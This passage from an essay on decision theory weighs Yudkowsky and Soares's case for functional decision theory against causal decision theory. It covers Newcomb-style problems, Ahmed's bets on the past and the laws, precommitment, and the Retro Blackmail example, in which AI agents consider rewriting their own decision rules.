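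### The papers' own defence

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated the complaint in their eighth footnote. They say that graphs are not the only way to formalise CDT and that some causal decision theorists don't fully endorse the paper's equations. But they say they rely on the graphs only for "the independence relations that they encode". In their example, Newcomb's problem, they need the graph to encode only that the player's choice has no causal influence on the prediction. They write that any version of CDT that respects the same relations, graphical or not, "will agree with our conclusions".

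Levinstein and Soares do more to introduce the alternatives, so Schwarz's complaint would have been unfair to their draft. They first explain CDT in terms of dependency hypotheses, citing Lewis and Joyce. They then write out a formula of Gibbard and Harper's kind and say that the differences between versions "will not matter to us". They adopt the do-operator only after this, for ease of exposition. They also state FDT both ways, first with hypotheses about what would happen if the agent's algorithm gave one output or another, and then with a graph.

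The footnote in *Functional Decision Theory* is a good reply for the table above, but it covers only versions of CDT that accept the causal relations in the graph, and only conclusions about what a CDT agent does. It may not cover an argument if the examples go beyond the conditions under which the formulas agree, if some causal decision theorist draws a different graph, or if the argument is about something other than the agent's choice.

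### Cases where the formulas disagree

Gallow's coin bet is a case of the first kind, and the draft by Levinstein and Soares contains a similar one. In their version of Ahmed's problem with Death and the coin toss, you value your life at $1,000, travel is free, and using the coin costs $1. Following the coin gives you an even chance of survival wherever Death is, so its value under Pearl's formula is 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. Whatever you believe about where Death is, at least one of going to Aleppo and staying in Damascus is worth $500 or more, so you don't buy the coin.

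Lewis's formula also gives $499. Gibbard and Harper's gives $0 if there is no fact about how the coin would land, but the coin still ranks last, so the choice of formula does not change the verdict. Levinstein and Soares concede in a footnote that some version of CDT might recommend buying the coin. They say the case counts against Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions, which are accounts of how an agent's beliefs about her own choice should settle as she deliberates.

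The same draft has a technical problem with Lewis's formula. In Lewis's theory, V(A and K) is an average over the worlds where A and K both hold, weighted by how likely those worlds are given A and K. But Levinstein and Soares make Death a perfect predictor, so if you don't toss a random coin, you are certain that you will not go to Aleppo while Death waits in Damascus. That combination has probability zero, which leaves the average undefined. Lewis admitted that his rule "falls silent" in such a case. He didn't expect one to arise, because he thought that every act was compatible with every dependency hypothesis, but an agent can still be certain that a possible combination won't occur. Skyrms's formula has the same gap, but Pearl's doesn't, because it doesn't use the probability of the combination. The problem is easy to fix, since Levinstein and Soares say that a nearly perfect predictor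 would serve them just as well, and Lewis's formula needs only a positive probability, however small.

The versions also disagree about acts that would have required different laws of nature. In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Schwarz discusses a case from the philosopher Cian Dorr. Frank has devoted his life to defending a deterministic theory of physics, which is true, and he would hate to have spent his life on a mistake. He would like to give $1,000 to charity but is fairly sure that he won't. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if Frank did give the money, the past would have been the same and the laws slightly different, so his theory would have been false. Under Gibbard and Harper's formula, read this way, he should not donate. A theory like Sobel's that counts only causal consequences avoids this problem, because the donation wouldn't cause Frank's theory to be false.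 These are hard cases for CDT, but in the two papers' examples no one's preferences depend on what the laws of physics are.

The example on which Levinstein and Soares put most weight doesn't depend on the formula at all. They call it Death on Olympus. Death has predicted where you will be and tells you that he is coming for you. You can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to you. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501. The payoffs in dollars are:

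| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Since Death is always right, people who climb get $500 and everyone else gets nothing. But in every column, climbing pays less than either of the other options. Your choice has no effect on where Death is, so each version of CDT gives the three columns the same probabilities whichever option you are considering. Climbing therefore comes last, whatever those probabilities are. Levinstein and Soares say that every standard version of CDT ranks climbing last, and they are right. One can dispute whether refusing to climb is a mistake, but they didn't reach the verdict by picking a convenient version of CDT.

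### A causal theorist who takes one box

They mention one possible exception, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's 2012 argument that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Spohn's causal model of the problem separates the player's decision from its execution, and he argues that CDT recommends one-boxing when applied to this model.

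A change of graph could do this. In Yudkowsky and Soares's graph, the player's predisposition influences both the prediction and her act, and a CDT agent intervenes on the act. Suppose instead that she intervenes on an earlier variable that influences both the prediction and her act. Setting it to "one box" then makes box B 99% likely to be full, so she takes one box. This still uses Pearl's formula, and Lewis's would give the same answer if one of his dependency hypotheses were "B will be full if I decide on one box and empty if I decide on both".

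Most causal decision theorists would reject such a graph. The predictor can respond only to what was already in place when she made her prediction, and a player still deciding in front of the boxes will probably think that her decision comes after the prediction. Levinstein and Soares call Spohn's version "very non-standard", which seems fair. So it isn't misleading to say that CDT recommends taking both boxes, as nearly all its defenders do.

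Spohn matters more to the case for a new theory. Yudkowsky and Soares report Gibbard and Harper's argument that a rational agent can't consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke in the smoking lesion, and they present FDT as the theory that does both. A causal theorist who followed Spohn would take one box and presumably also smoke, because her decision doesn't affect whether she has the lesion. If so, CDT could give both answers with a different graph. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite Spohn's paper, in a list of earlier work with ideas "reminiscent of FDT", but they don't mention there that he was defending a form of CDT. This is a small omission, and using Lewis's formula instead of Pearl's would not have fixed it.

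The choice of Pearl's version could be a more serious problem for the argument Schwarz was discussing when he objected to that choice. Yudkowsky and Soares say that causal decision theorists ask us to imagine a different act from an unchanged decision function, which they compare to imagining a working calculator that gives the wrong sum. Footnote 8 doesn't remove this problem, because two versions of CDT can recommend the same boxes for the same $1,000 and still ask the agent to imagine different things. Pearl's do-operator changes the act and leaves everything upstream alone, so it is natural to picture the decision function as unchanged. Gallow points out that theories of this kind stipulate what their counterfactuals hold fixed, whereas Lewis used English counterfactuals on their standard reading. Schwarz thinks that even Pearl's theory plausibly avoids impossible suppositions, and that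 Lewis's, Joyce's and Skyrms's certainly do. If he is right about those three, Yudkowsky and Soares have at most found a fault in one formulation of CDT and attributed it to the whole theory.

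## Does causal decision theory ask agents to imagine impossible situations?

The sentence Schwarz objects to comes from a discussion of dominance, the argument that taking both boxes pays more whatever is in box B. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this argument holds the prediction fixed while the act varies, and they conclude that it also holds the decision function's output fixed. They compare this to a working calculator that adds 6288 and 1048 and shows 3159, although the sum is still 7336.

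Schwarz replies that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we are considering a situation in which your decision function outputs one-boxing. If he is right, this is a clear case of false attribution.

### What Carl imagines

Yudkowsky and Soares give a good test case. Carl follows CDT and faces a predictor who is never wrong. He takes both boxes, finds box B empty, and leaves with $1,000. When asked what would have happened if he had taken only box B, he says he would have left with nothing, so he is glad he took both.

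Both sides agree that Carl would say this. They disagree about the scenario he has in mind when he says it:

| | What happened | Carl's scenario, per Yudkowsky and Soares | Carl's scenario, per Schwarz | FDT's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision function's output | both | both | one | one |
| Act | both | one | one | one |
| Prediction | both | both | both | one |
| Box B | empty | empty | empty | full |
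| Takings | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Carl imagines his reasoning ending in "take both" while his hands take one box. In Schwarz's version, he imagines deciding on one box and taking it. The payoff is the same in both versions, so CDT recommends two boxes either way, and we can't tell from its advice which version is right.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach their version by arguing that CDT must hold the output of Carl's decision function fixed, because it holds the prediction fixed and the prediction always matches the output. This doesn't follow, because in both versions the predictor is wrong about what Carl does, and once the scenario includes a mistaken prediction, the prediction can stay the same while the output changes. Schwarz's version is also closer to how people normally imagine having acted differently. Someone who wonders what would have happened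 if she had ordered the fish imagines choosing the fish, not choosing the steak and hearing herself say "fish".

### Contrary to what?

Carl's scenario could be impossible in three senses. It might contradict logic or mathematics, as a largest prime number would. It might conflict with the laws of nature, given the past. Or it might conflict with the stipulation that the predictor never errs. The calculator comparison suggests a conflict with mathematics, but the argument in most of the paper's section on "Impossible Interventions" is only that Carl imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake.

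An agent who follows CDT does imagine the predictor being wrong, and defenders of CDT accept this. Arif Ahmed, in *Causal Decision Theory is false* (2010), cites Lewis and Sobel as people who would take both boxes even if the predictor were certain to be right. They can say this consistently because "the predictor never errs" describes what does happen, not what would have happened. Similarly, a driver who never has an accident would still have had one if she had shut her eyes on the motorway.

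In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right only 99% of the time, so a mistake isn't impossible in any sense. But it is still odd for Carl to imagine a predictor with a 1% error rate having a 99% chance of being wrong. He does this if he is sure he will take both boxes, because he then thinks box B is 99% likely to be empty and keeps that probability when he imagines taking only box B.

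Whether the scenario breaks a law of nature depends on how counterfactuals work. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) discusses two friends, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel. So if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls this kind of reasoning, from a different present to a different past, backtracking. He thinks it is legitimate in some conversations, but we soon slip back into the standard reading, on which the quarrel still happened and Jim somehow overcame his pride.

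Causal decision theorists use the standard reading. Yudkowsky and Soares backtrack when they contrast Carl's answer with "what we know would have happened" if he had taken one box, namely that box B would have been full. They add a condition about the past in brackets: "if CDT were the predictably-one-box sort of decision theory". Schwarz grants that a very reliable predictor can make such a reading available, a point he credits to the philosopher Terry Horgan. So Carl and his critics both understand the question, but they disagree about which reading should guide a choice.

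The standard reading runs into a problem if the world is deterministic. As Lewis defines determinism, two possible worlds that obey the same deterministic laws are exactly alike either at all times or at none. So if Carl had taken one box, either the whole past would have been different or something would have broken the laws. Lewis describes a recipe that works for ordinary cases, in which the past stays as it was until shortly before the act, a brief transition follows, and the actual laws hold from then on. The transition prevents absurd jumps. For example, a match lying a foot away from its box needs time to get there before anyone can strike it.

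Philosophers call the breach of natural law during the transition a small miracle. In Ahmed's example, Richard Nixon did not press the button on his washing machine. The nearest world where he did press it is the same as the actual world until just before the press, when a neuron fires in his brain that did not fire in the actual world.

Carl's scenario can work in the same way. The predictor studied him yesterday. Just before he chose, a miracle made a neuron fire, his reasoning ended in "take one box", and he took it. The predictor erred because it worked from the state of the world before the miracle and assumed that the laws would hold, so it did not "inexplicably falter", as Yudkowsky and Soares complain that predictors do in Carl's scenarios. The story breaks a law of our world without contradicting itself, because a world with slightly different laws is still possible. It also fits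 Schwarz's column in the table, provided the miracle comes early enough to change Carl's mind. A miracle in the nerves of his arm would fit Yudkowsky and Soares's column and would also be free of contradiction. If the laws are not deterministic, the story may not need a miracle at all.

Bentham's Bulldog defends CDT differently. He says the theory holds fixed only which things depend causally on the act, "not the initial conditions". A causal agent therefore never has to imagine performing one act when the initial conditions determine another. This defence does not fit Lewis's account, which does hold the initial conditions fixed. Lewis avoids the contradiction by allowing some violation of the laws.

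Yudkowsky and Soares's description fits Pearl's version of CDT better. The do-operator sets Carl's act to "one box" but leaves his predisposition at "two-boxer", much as they say.

Even this isn't a contradiction. In Pearl's model, a rule gives the value of each variable from the values of its causes. The do-operator replaces the rule for Carl's act with a fixed value, and a contradiction would arise only if the old rule also stayed in force. The calculator comparison keeps the old rule in force by specifying that the calculator works properly. Without that condition, a broken calculator could show 3159 for 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares say elsewhere that a cosmic ray could make a calculator show the wrong number.

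Schwarz defended even Pearl's theory on this point in 2018, but he had been more worried in a 2014 blog post, *Decision-making under determinism*. There he considered using counterfactuals like Pearl's in a deterministic world, and asked whether the imagined outcome would include the past, the laws and the changed act. If it would include all three, the outcome is contradictory, and he didn't see how to assign a value to it. If the theory leaves this open, the outcome is incomplete. This is a real gap, but it matters little in Newcomb's problem, where Carl only needs to know how much money he would get.

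### An agent whose program is known

The best reply on MIRI's behalf is to replace Carl with a computer program. Suppose we know its code and its input, and that running the code on that input gives "take both". That result is a provable mathematical fact. If "your decision function" names the function this code computes, then Schwarz's scenario, in which your decision function outputs one-boxing, is now the mathematically impossible one. Yudkowsky and Soares's version, in which the function outputs "both" and the machine picks up one box, requires only a malfunction.

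Schwarz can answer that "your decision function" means whichever function the machine happens to compute. A machine with different code, or with one bit flipped in its memory, would compute a different function, and that function could output "take one" without contradicting mathematics. So a causal theorist can suppose that the machine computes a different function, or that it computes the same function but the link between its output and the arm that picks up the boxes is broken. Either is a physical change that one of Lewis's small miracles could bring about.

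The reply still has some force, because the causal theorist is now imagining a fault in one machine. The predictor's copy of the program has no fault, so it still outputs "take both", and box B stays empty. A programmer deciding what the program should output may have little interest in what would happen if it malfunctioned, since it will nearly always run correctly and any accurate copy will give the same answer. This is a good reason to ask a different question from CDT's, but it doesn't show that CDT's question involves a mathematical impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT's question does involve one.

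Near the end of their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the scenarios of both theories "contain impossibilities". For CDT, their reason is that its agents always end up in worlds where the predictions were accurate. This claim is much weaker than the calculator comparison. They also argue that the two theories have "analogous difficulties" with control, because a deterministic agent can take only one action, just as a function can give only one output for a given input.

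Soares made a similar point more strongly in a remark quoted by a commenter under Schwarz's 2018 post. He said that the whole reason to write an algorithm that compares actions is to make it contradictory for the algorithm to output a bad one. If so, any deterministic program that deliberates is considering options that are mathematically impossible. The analogy with Carl is fair but not exact, because his other act conflicts with the past and the laws taken together, and a causal theorist can give up one of them. If we keep the function and the input, we can give up only the mathematics.

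### Betting on the past

Philosophers have pressed a related point against CDT independently of MIRI. Causal decision theorists often say that an agent should hold fixed whatever she can't influence and vary only her act. She can't influence the distant past or the laws of nature. But if the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together determine what she will do, so, as Schwarz observed in 2014, we can't hold both fixed while varying her act. Taken literally, the rule therefore requires her to suppose a contradiction. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, says it is easy to turn this difficulty into full-blown counterexamples to CDT.

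Ahmed devised the best-known ones. In his 2010 paper, Suzie believes that the laws are deterministic but that she is free to raise or lower her hand. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers it. Each movement of her hand places a bet:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | win $10 | lose $1 |
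| Lower hand | win $1 | lose $10 |

If Suzie lowers her hand, then P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. She knows all this in advance, so it seems obvious that she should lower it. But P is about the state of the world millions of years ago, which she can't affect, so CDT uses the same probability *q* for P when evaluating both acts. Raising her hand is then worth 11*q* − 1 dollars and lowering it is worth 11*q* − 10. Raising is worth $9 more whatever *q* is, so if Suzie follows CDT, she raises her hand and is certain to lose $1.

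Ahmed says he tried the case out in philosophy seminars and pubs, and that everybody preferred to lower their hand. The causal decision theorists among them insisted that CDT doesn't really recommend raising it.

Ahmed argues that CDT is committed to counting the boxes in the table where Suzie wins $10 or loses $10, even if she can't do either. Before she decides, Suzie thinks there is some chance that P would be true if she lowered her hand. Because P is about the past, CDT gives P the same chance of being true if she raised her hand. She therefore gives weight to winning $10, although she is certain that it won't happen, just as Carl gives weight to a perfect predictor's mistake. She could win the $10 only if something broke the laws of nature. Ahmed argues that raising her hand amounts to betting $1, at ten to one, that the laws will have failed five minutes from now.

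Ahmed admits that this resembles Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, but he thinks his case is harder to dismiss. Many thoughtful people would take both boxes, while nobody he asked would raise their hand. He also argues that only a "space cadet", the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's term, would believe in a supernatural predictor, while plenty of sensible people believe in determinism. Strict determinism isn't essential. In a version with probabilistic laws, CDT recommends a bet at three to one on something only 20% likely, which loses 20 cents on average for each $1 staked, over a bet that would gain 20 cents on average.

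Schwarz is not persuaded by the bet on the past. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, he says that it looks to him like Newcomb's problem, with P in the role of the prediction, and that raising your hand seems the better choice if anything. He suspects that Ahmed's presentation misleads people. If a bookmaker settles the bet by looking at Suzie's hand, her winnings depend on her hand and not on the distant past, so under CDT she should lower it. She should also lower it if the bet is only that the past causes her to lower her hand, because she can make that false by raising it.

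Other causal decision theorists would rather let Suzie keep her dollar. Elga (2021) reports two of their strategies in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson exclude combinations of acts and hypotheses that the laws rule out, so Suzie would compare a $1 win with a $1 loss. Joyce denies that such a case is a genuine Newcomb problem, to which the dominance argument would apply.

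### Betting on the laws

Small miracles cause a more serious problem in another of Ahmed's cases. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) describes a scientist who is writing the conclusion of a paper about a deterministic theory, L. She is almost certain that L is true, and she can either endorse it or deny it. She cares only about being right, which she values at 1, and she values being wrong at 0. Obviously, she should endorse L.

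But suppose L is true and she is going to endorse it. On Lewis's account, if she had denied it, a small miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and her denial correct. Williamson and Sandgren show that, on this account, denying L would be right in every case where endorsing it would be right. If CDT relies on these counterfactuals, it therefore permits her to deny a theory she is almost certain is true. Schwarz thinks this is the serious challenge, and he agrees with Ahmed about what she should do in this case.

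One of Williamson and Sandgren's solutions lets the scientist consider impossible worlds. In these worlds the past is the same, L is still true, and the two together determine that she endorses L, yet she denies it. Because L is true there, her denial is wrong, which is the result we want. To stop one contradiction from making everything true, they say that the nearest impossible worlds contain as few impossibilities as possible. Schwarz mentions that he once suggested a similar response.

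His question "Who says that?" now has an answer. Some defenders of CDT have proposed that an agent should imagine doing something that the facts she holds fixed rule out, which is very close to what Yudkowsky and Soares described. But Williamson and Sandgren present this as a modification of the standard theory for a special class of problems, and their paper came out after *Functional Decision Theory*. They also offer a solution that uses only possible worlds. They take the scientist's question to be about whether the actual world obeys L, so a miracle in some other world does not change the answer.

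Dorr's solution is to keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. According to Schwarz, this gives the answers Ahmed wants in both cases, but it means that if you had moved your hand differently, the state of the world thousands of years ago would have been different. Schwarz is inclined to say that CDT yields no recommendation in either case, because the suppositions it would need are undefined.

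Elga proves that it is hard to do better than this. His proof covers every theory that values an act by supposing that one does it and then averaging over possible worlds. This includes EDT and the versions of CDT due to Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce. Let D be a deterministic theory that you think is probably true, and let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you now raise your hand. Elga considers two problems:

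- You raise your hand to endorse D or lower it to deny D, and you care only about being right. You should raise it.
- You badly want H to be true, and you slightly prefer lowering your hand. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the million, so a causal decision theorist should want you to lower it.

Write P(D | raise) for the probability of D on the supposition that you raise your hand, however the theory handles suppositions. To get the first answer, a theory needs P(D | raise) to be greater than P(not D | lower). To get the second answer however much you want H, it needs P(H | lower) to be at least as great as P(H | raise). But in any possible world where D is true and you raise your hand, H is true. And in any possible world where H is true and you lower your hand, D is false. Putting these together:

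P(D | raise) > P(not D | lower) ≥ P(H | lower) ≥ P(H | raise) ≥ P(D | raise)

This would make a number greater than itself, so no theory of this kind can give both answers. Allowing impossible worlds avoids this problem because they include worlds where D and H are both true and you lower your hand anyway. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco tries to avoid it differently, by treating the laws of nature as predictors and stressing that CDT's advice can depend on what the agent expects to do.

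The proof gives causal decision theorists a reason to consider impossible situations when an agent has a stake in what the laws of nature are. Carl has no such stake, so to work out what taking one box would have paid, he only needs to imagine a world where the laws have a small exception.

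## Do the papers ignore precommitment and self-modification?

If Carl had committed to taking one box before the predictor studied him, as CDT would have recommended, he could have left with a million dollars. Commenters on LessWrong sometimes complain that the case against CDT therefore seems to ignore precommitment. They say that a causal agent who hears the rules early enough and can commit in advance wins Newcomb's problem without any new theory.

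Neither Schwarz nor MacAskill complains in his critique of FDT that the papers ignore precommitment, and no philosopher seems to have made this complaint in print. It would be hard to defend, because Yudkowsky and Soares bring up precommitment early in their paper and return to it several times. The complaint is partly right, though, as the LessWrong post *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case* illustrates. In its version of the problem, you submit a computer program, a person reads the code and fills the boxes accordingly, and the program then chooses. As the post says, one-boxers and two-boxers would both submit a program that takes one box, but they would still disagree about what to do if they were standing in front of the boxes with nothing submitted.

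### What a causal agent would pay

Suppose that a causal agent can buy a device that will force her to take one box, and that the predictor hasn't yet examined her. Without the device, she knows she will take both boxes, so she expects $11,000. If she buys it, the predictor will probably foresee that she will take one box, so she expects $990,000. Buying the device affects the prediction, so under CDT she would pay up to the full difference of $979,000 for it.

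After the prediction, taking one box instead of two loses her $1,000 whatever is in box B, so she would pay nothing for the device and up to $1,000 to get rid of it.

In *The Newcomb Problem* (2004), the philosopher Simon Burgess argues that what you should do depends on whether the predictor has already gained the information used for the forecast. Before then, you can still influence what goes into the box, so you should commit yourself to taking only that box. Afterwards, you should take both.

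The commitment has to be more than a resolution. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses of binding. One is an extra option, like the device, that takes you straight to the result of a plan. The other is the willpower to carry out a plan once you have made it. Willpower can't help someone who always follows CDT, because if she carried out a plan that she should abandon according to CDT, she would no longer be following it. Both she and the predictor can foresee that she will abandon a resolution to take one box, so making one won't win her the million.

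Yudkowsky and Soares use offers of this kind to argue that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion. They imagine offering a causal agent two binding commitments. Before the prediction, she can commit to taking only one box, and before the cancer spreads, she can commit to giving up smoking. She would accept the first offer and decline the second, because only the first improves her chances of getting what she wants. They conclude that the two problems must differ in a way that matters to the decision. A causal theorist can agree that the problems differ when the offers are made, but will deny that any relevant difference remains after the prediction.

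In another of their examples, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent pays her $1,000 within a day. She can't stop the program herself, so she starts it only if she predicts the agent will pay. Once it is running, a causal agent pays. But Yudkowsky and Soares add that the agent would have paid beforehand to commit to refusing.

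How much she would have paid to bind herself depends on the blackmailer's accuracy. If the blackmailer is never wrong, binding saves the full $1,000. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, a bound agent loses $900 on average, so binding is worth only $100. At 0.11%, the average loss is $1,100 and binding isn't worthwhile. (The paper prints this rate as 0.011%, which must be a slip, since the average loss would then be only $110.) An FDT agent makes the same comparison even after receiving the threat. Without a contract, she refuses at the lower error rate and pays at the higher one, which is what a causal agent would have wanted a contract to make her do.

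### What CDT would turn itself into

An AI might be able to go further and rewrite its own rule for making decisions. Soares opened his 2014 post, *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, by saying that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built on CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. That opening leaves out what the AI would use instead, and a reader could easily assume it would be something like FDT.

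Soares and Fallenstein corrected that impression the following year. They were answering a natural objection to their research, that programmers don't need to find the right way of making decisions first if an intelligent system can repair its own.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Events happen in this order:

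1. The agent has a chance to rewrite its decision rule.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. Each copy has a chance to rewrite its rule.
4. The two copies play.

At step 1, any change the agent makes to itself will carry over to the copy. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and the agent will get 2. If it keeps its rule, both will defect and the agent will get 1. So CDT recommends the rewrite. But if the agent still has its old rule at step 3, CDT recommends keeping it, because changing itself no longer changes the copy, and defecting scores 1 more whatever the copy does.

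The agent wants the same things at both steps, but how much of the world its choice can influence has changed. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. They say that CDT's target drifts over time and that CDT recommends paying to stop the drift. An agent that follows this advice at noon will from then on do whatever a causal agent at noon would have judged best.

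In Newcomb's problem, the successor's choice depends on when the predictor got her information:

| Predictor's information dates from | Unmodified CDT | CDT's successor | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the rewrite | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| after the rewrite | both boxes | one box | one box |

Yudkowsky and Soares accurately summarize this result in one sentence, saying that according to CDT, an agent should stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in Newcomb-like problems already under way. They cite Arntzenius's 2008 paper and Soares and Fallenstein. They also report that some causal decision theorists accept this inconsistency over time as rational, citing Burgess and a 2015 conversation with Joyce. Readers can't check the conversation, but the report fits Joyce's dialogue between Rachel and Irene.

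They overstate the point when they add that CDT advises agents to change their way of making decisions "as soon as possible". CDT recommends this only to agents who expect to gain from the change. They also praise CDT for recognising "its own flaws", but a causal theorist would say that the agent sees an opportunity to influence a predictor. They describe the agent's behaviour correctly, but whether it reveals a flaw in CDT is disputed.

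### Blackmail from the past

Soares and Fallenstein argue that even a few old predictions matter, however well the successor does after the rewrite, because anyone who has the agent's original source code can put the successor in a problem that began earlier. They call their example Retro Blackmail.

A wealthy AI system trades on the stock market. A researcher has a copy of its original code and a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Once released, the virus can be deactivated only by a payment of $100 million from the system. The researcher is honest, predicts the system's behaviour perfectly from the code, and will release the virus only if confident of getting the money. The system knows all this. After the researcher has obtained the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the system can modify itself so that it will never pay.

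A causal agent declines the modification. The researcher is studying the original code, and nothing the system does now can change that code. If the code leads to a system that commits itself to refusing, the researcher won't make the threat, whatever this system does. If it leads to one that would pay, the researcher will make the threat anyway, and paying $100 million will be better than losing $150 million. The modification can therefore only do harm. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal agent might even pay to avoid it. An agent certain that the researcher will predict payment expects to save $50 million by being able to pay, so it would give up $49 million to keep that ability.

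They would like a theory that supports a different line of reasoning, in which the system should modify itself because the researcher's model of it will face the same choice and reach the same conclusion. If that conclusion is "modify", the researcher will foresee a refusal and release nothing.

The derivation for CDT is correct if the researcher looks only at the system's old code. If the system could show the researcher its new code, modifying itself would influence the decision to release the virus, and CDT would recommend the modification. But when Soares and Fallenstein say that the system should "clearly" modify itself, they assume the answer to the disputed question. Though everyone can agree that it would have been better to start with code that led to a refusal, a causal theorist denies that this gives a system already running different code a reason to bind itself.

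The same paper explains why acting as one would have precommitted is not enough to turn CDT into FDT. One can amend CDT to choose the best policy (a rule for what to do after each possible observation) and then stick to it. The amended theory refuses to pay in the ordinary version of the blackmail case, where the researcher steals the code after the policy is in place. In Retro Blackmail it still pays, because choosing a policy now doesn't affect the old code. To make it refuse there, Soares and Fallenstein need a second change, which is to suppose that the algorithm gives a different output wherever it runs.

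### Does a good reason to bind yourself become a good reason to act?

CDT's defenders and critics agree about when a causal agent would commit herself to an act in advance, but they disagree about whether this shows anything about the act itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it does, and one of their main examples is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case.

An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Assume that the driver is equally likely to misjudge an honest promise and a lie. The average losses are then:

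Will pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Won't pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

A contract that forces her to pay is worth $979,010 to a causal agent while she is still in the desert, but minus $1,000 once she is in the city. By then she has been rescued and the driver can't undo it, so CDT recommends keeping the money. Without a contract, she knows in the desert that she would keep it, so she can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave her there. A follower of EDT has the same problem, because in the city it would be bad news to learn that she was $1,000 poorer.

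Yudkowsky and Soares call this case "precisely equivalent" to the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. The figures support this, since the averages in the transparent-box version, $990,010 and $11,000, are also $979,010 apart. Yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. The paper suggests that this may be because of the framing, or because people feel it is wrong to cheat someone who has saved their life.

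They infer from such cases that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave, predictably, as though you had committed. Commitments take foresight and can cost money, so an agent who doesn't need them is better off. They also think the correct decision theory should endorse its own use.

Causal theorists can accept all the figures and reject the inference, because signing the contract in the desert gets you a lift, whereas paying in the city gets you nothing. Being predictable is useful, but the driver has already made her prediction by the time you reach the cash machine, so paying can't make you any more predictable than you were.

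*Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess, 2012) compares Newcomb's problem to the toxin puzzle. In that puzzle, someone offers you a fortune if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. If you have the intention at midnight, you get the money whether or not you drink. You therefore have an excellent reason to form the intention, but after midnight you have no reason to drink. According to Burgess, both puzzles show that you can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it.

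The demand that a theory endorse its own use also needs restricting, as Yudkowsky recognised in 2010. Yudkowsky and Soares compare theories only on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. Schwarz replies that causal theorists won't count Newcomb's problem as fair in this sense, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the player can't control.

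Yudkowsky and Soares say that their argument about precommitment gets its force from a further argument about utility. They argue that FDT agents get more of what they want, so anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children. Schwarz doesn't find this strange. He opens his critique by calling it standard lore that it would sometimes be better to be irrational. For example, a man who would expose his blackmailer even if it ruined him is safer than one who would sensibly pay, as long as people know this about him.

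Academic philosophers disagree about this among themselves, as well as with MIRI. Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, also defend taking one box by appealing to coherence over time. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through even though the ball has already left. They argue that the need for coherence links a player's choice to the earlier states of mind that the predictor relied on, and that the usual argument for two-boxing goes wrong by ignoring this link. A causal theorist will presumably answer that a golfer who could win $1,000 by stopping dead after hitting the ball should stop.

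Schwarz also takes the general problem seriously in the blog post *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. He grants that some forms of CDT violate the principle that if it is rational to choose a plan, it should be rational to carry it out. They violate it even for ideally rational agents whose basic desires don't change and who learn nothing relevant between choices. So a critic can find this kind of inconsistency in CDT without misdescribing it, though whether the inconsistency counts against the theory is a separate question.

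### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz also suggests that designers who want an agent that resists blackmail and cooperates with its twin can keep CDT and change the agent's desires. In his prisoner's dilemma example, Twinky has been arrested with her clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years.

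A selfish Twinky confesses, because this shortens her own sentence whatever her clone does. Now suppose she minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, so that she adds the two sentences together:

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| Twinky confesses | 10 years | 10 years |

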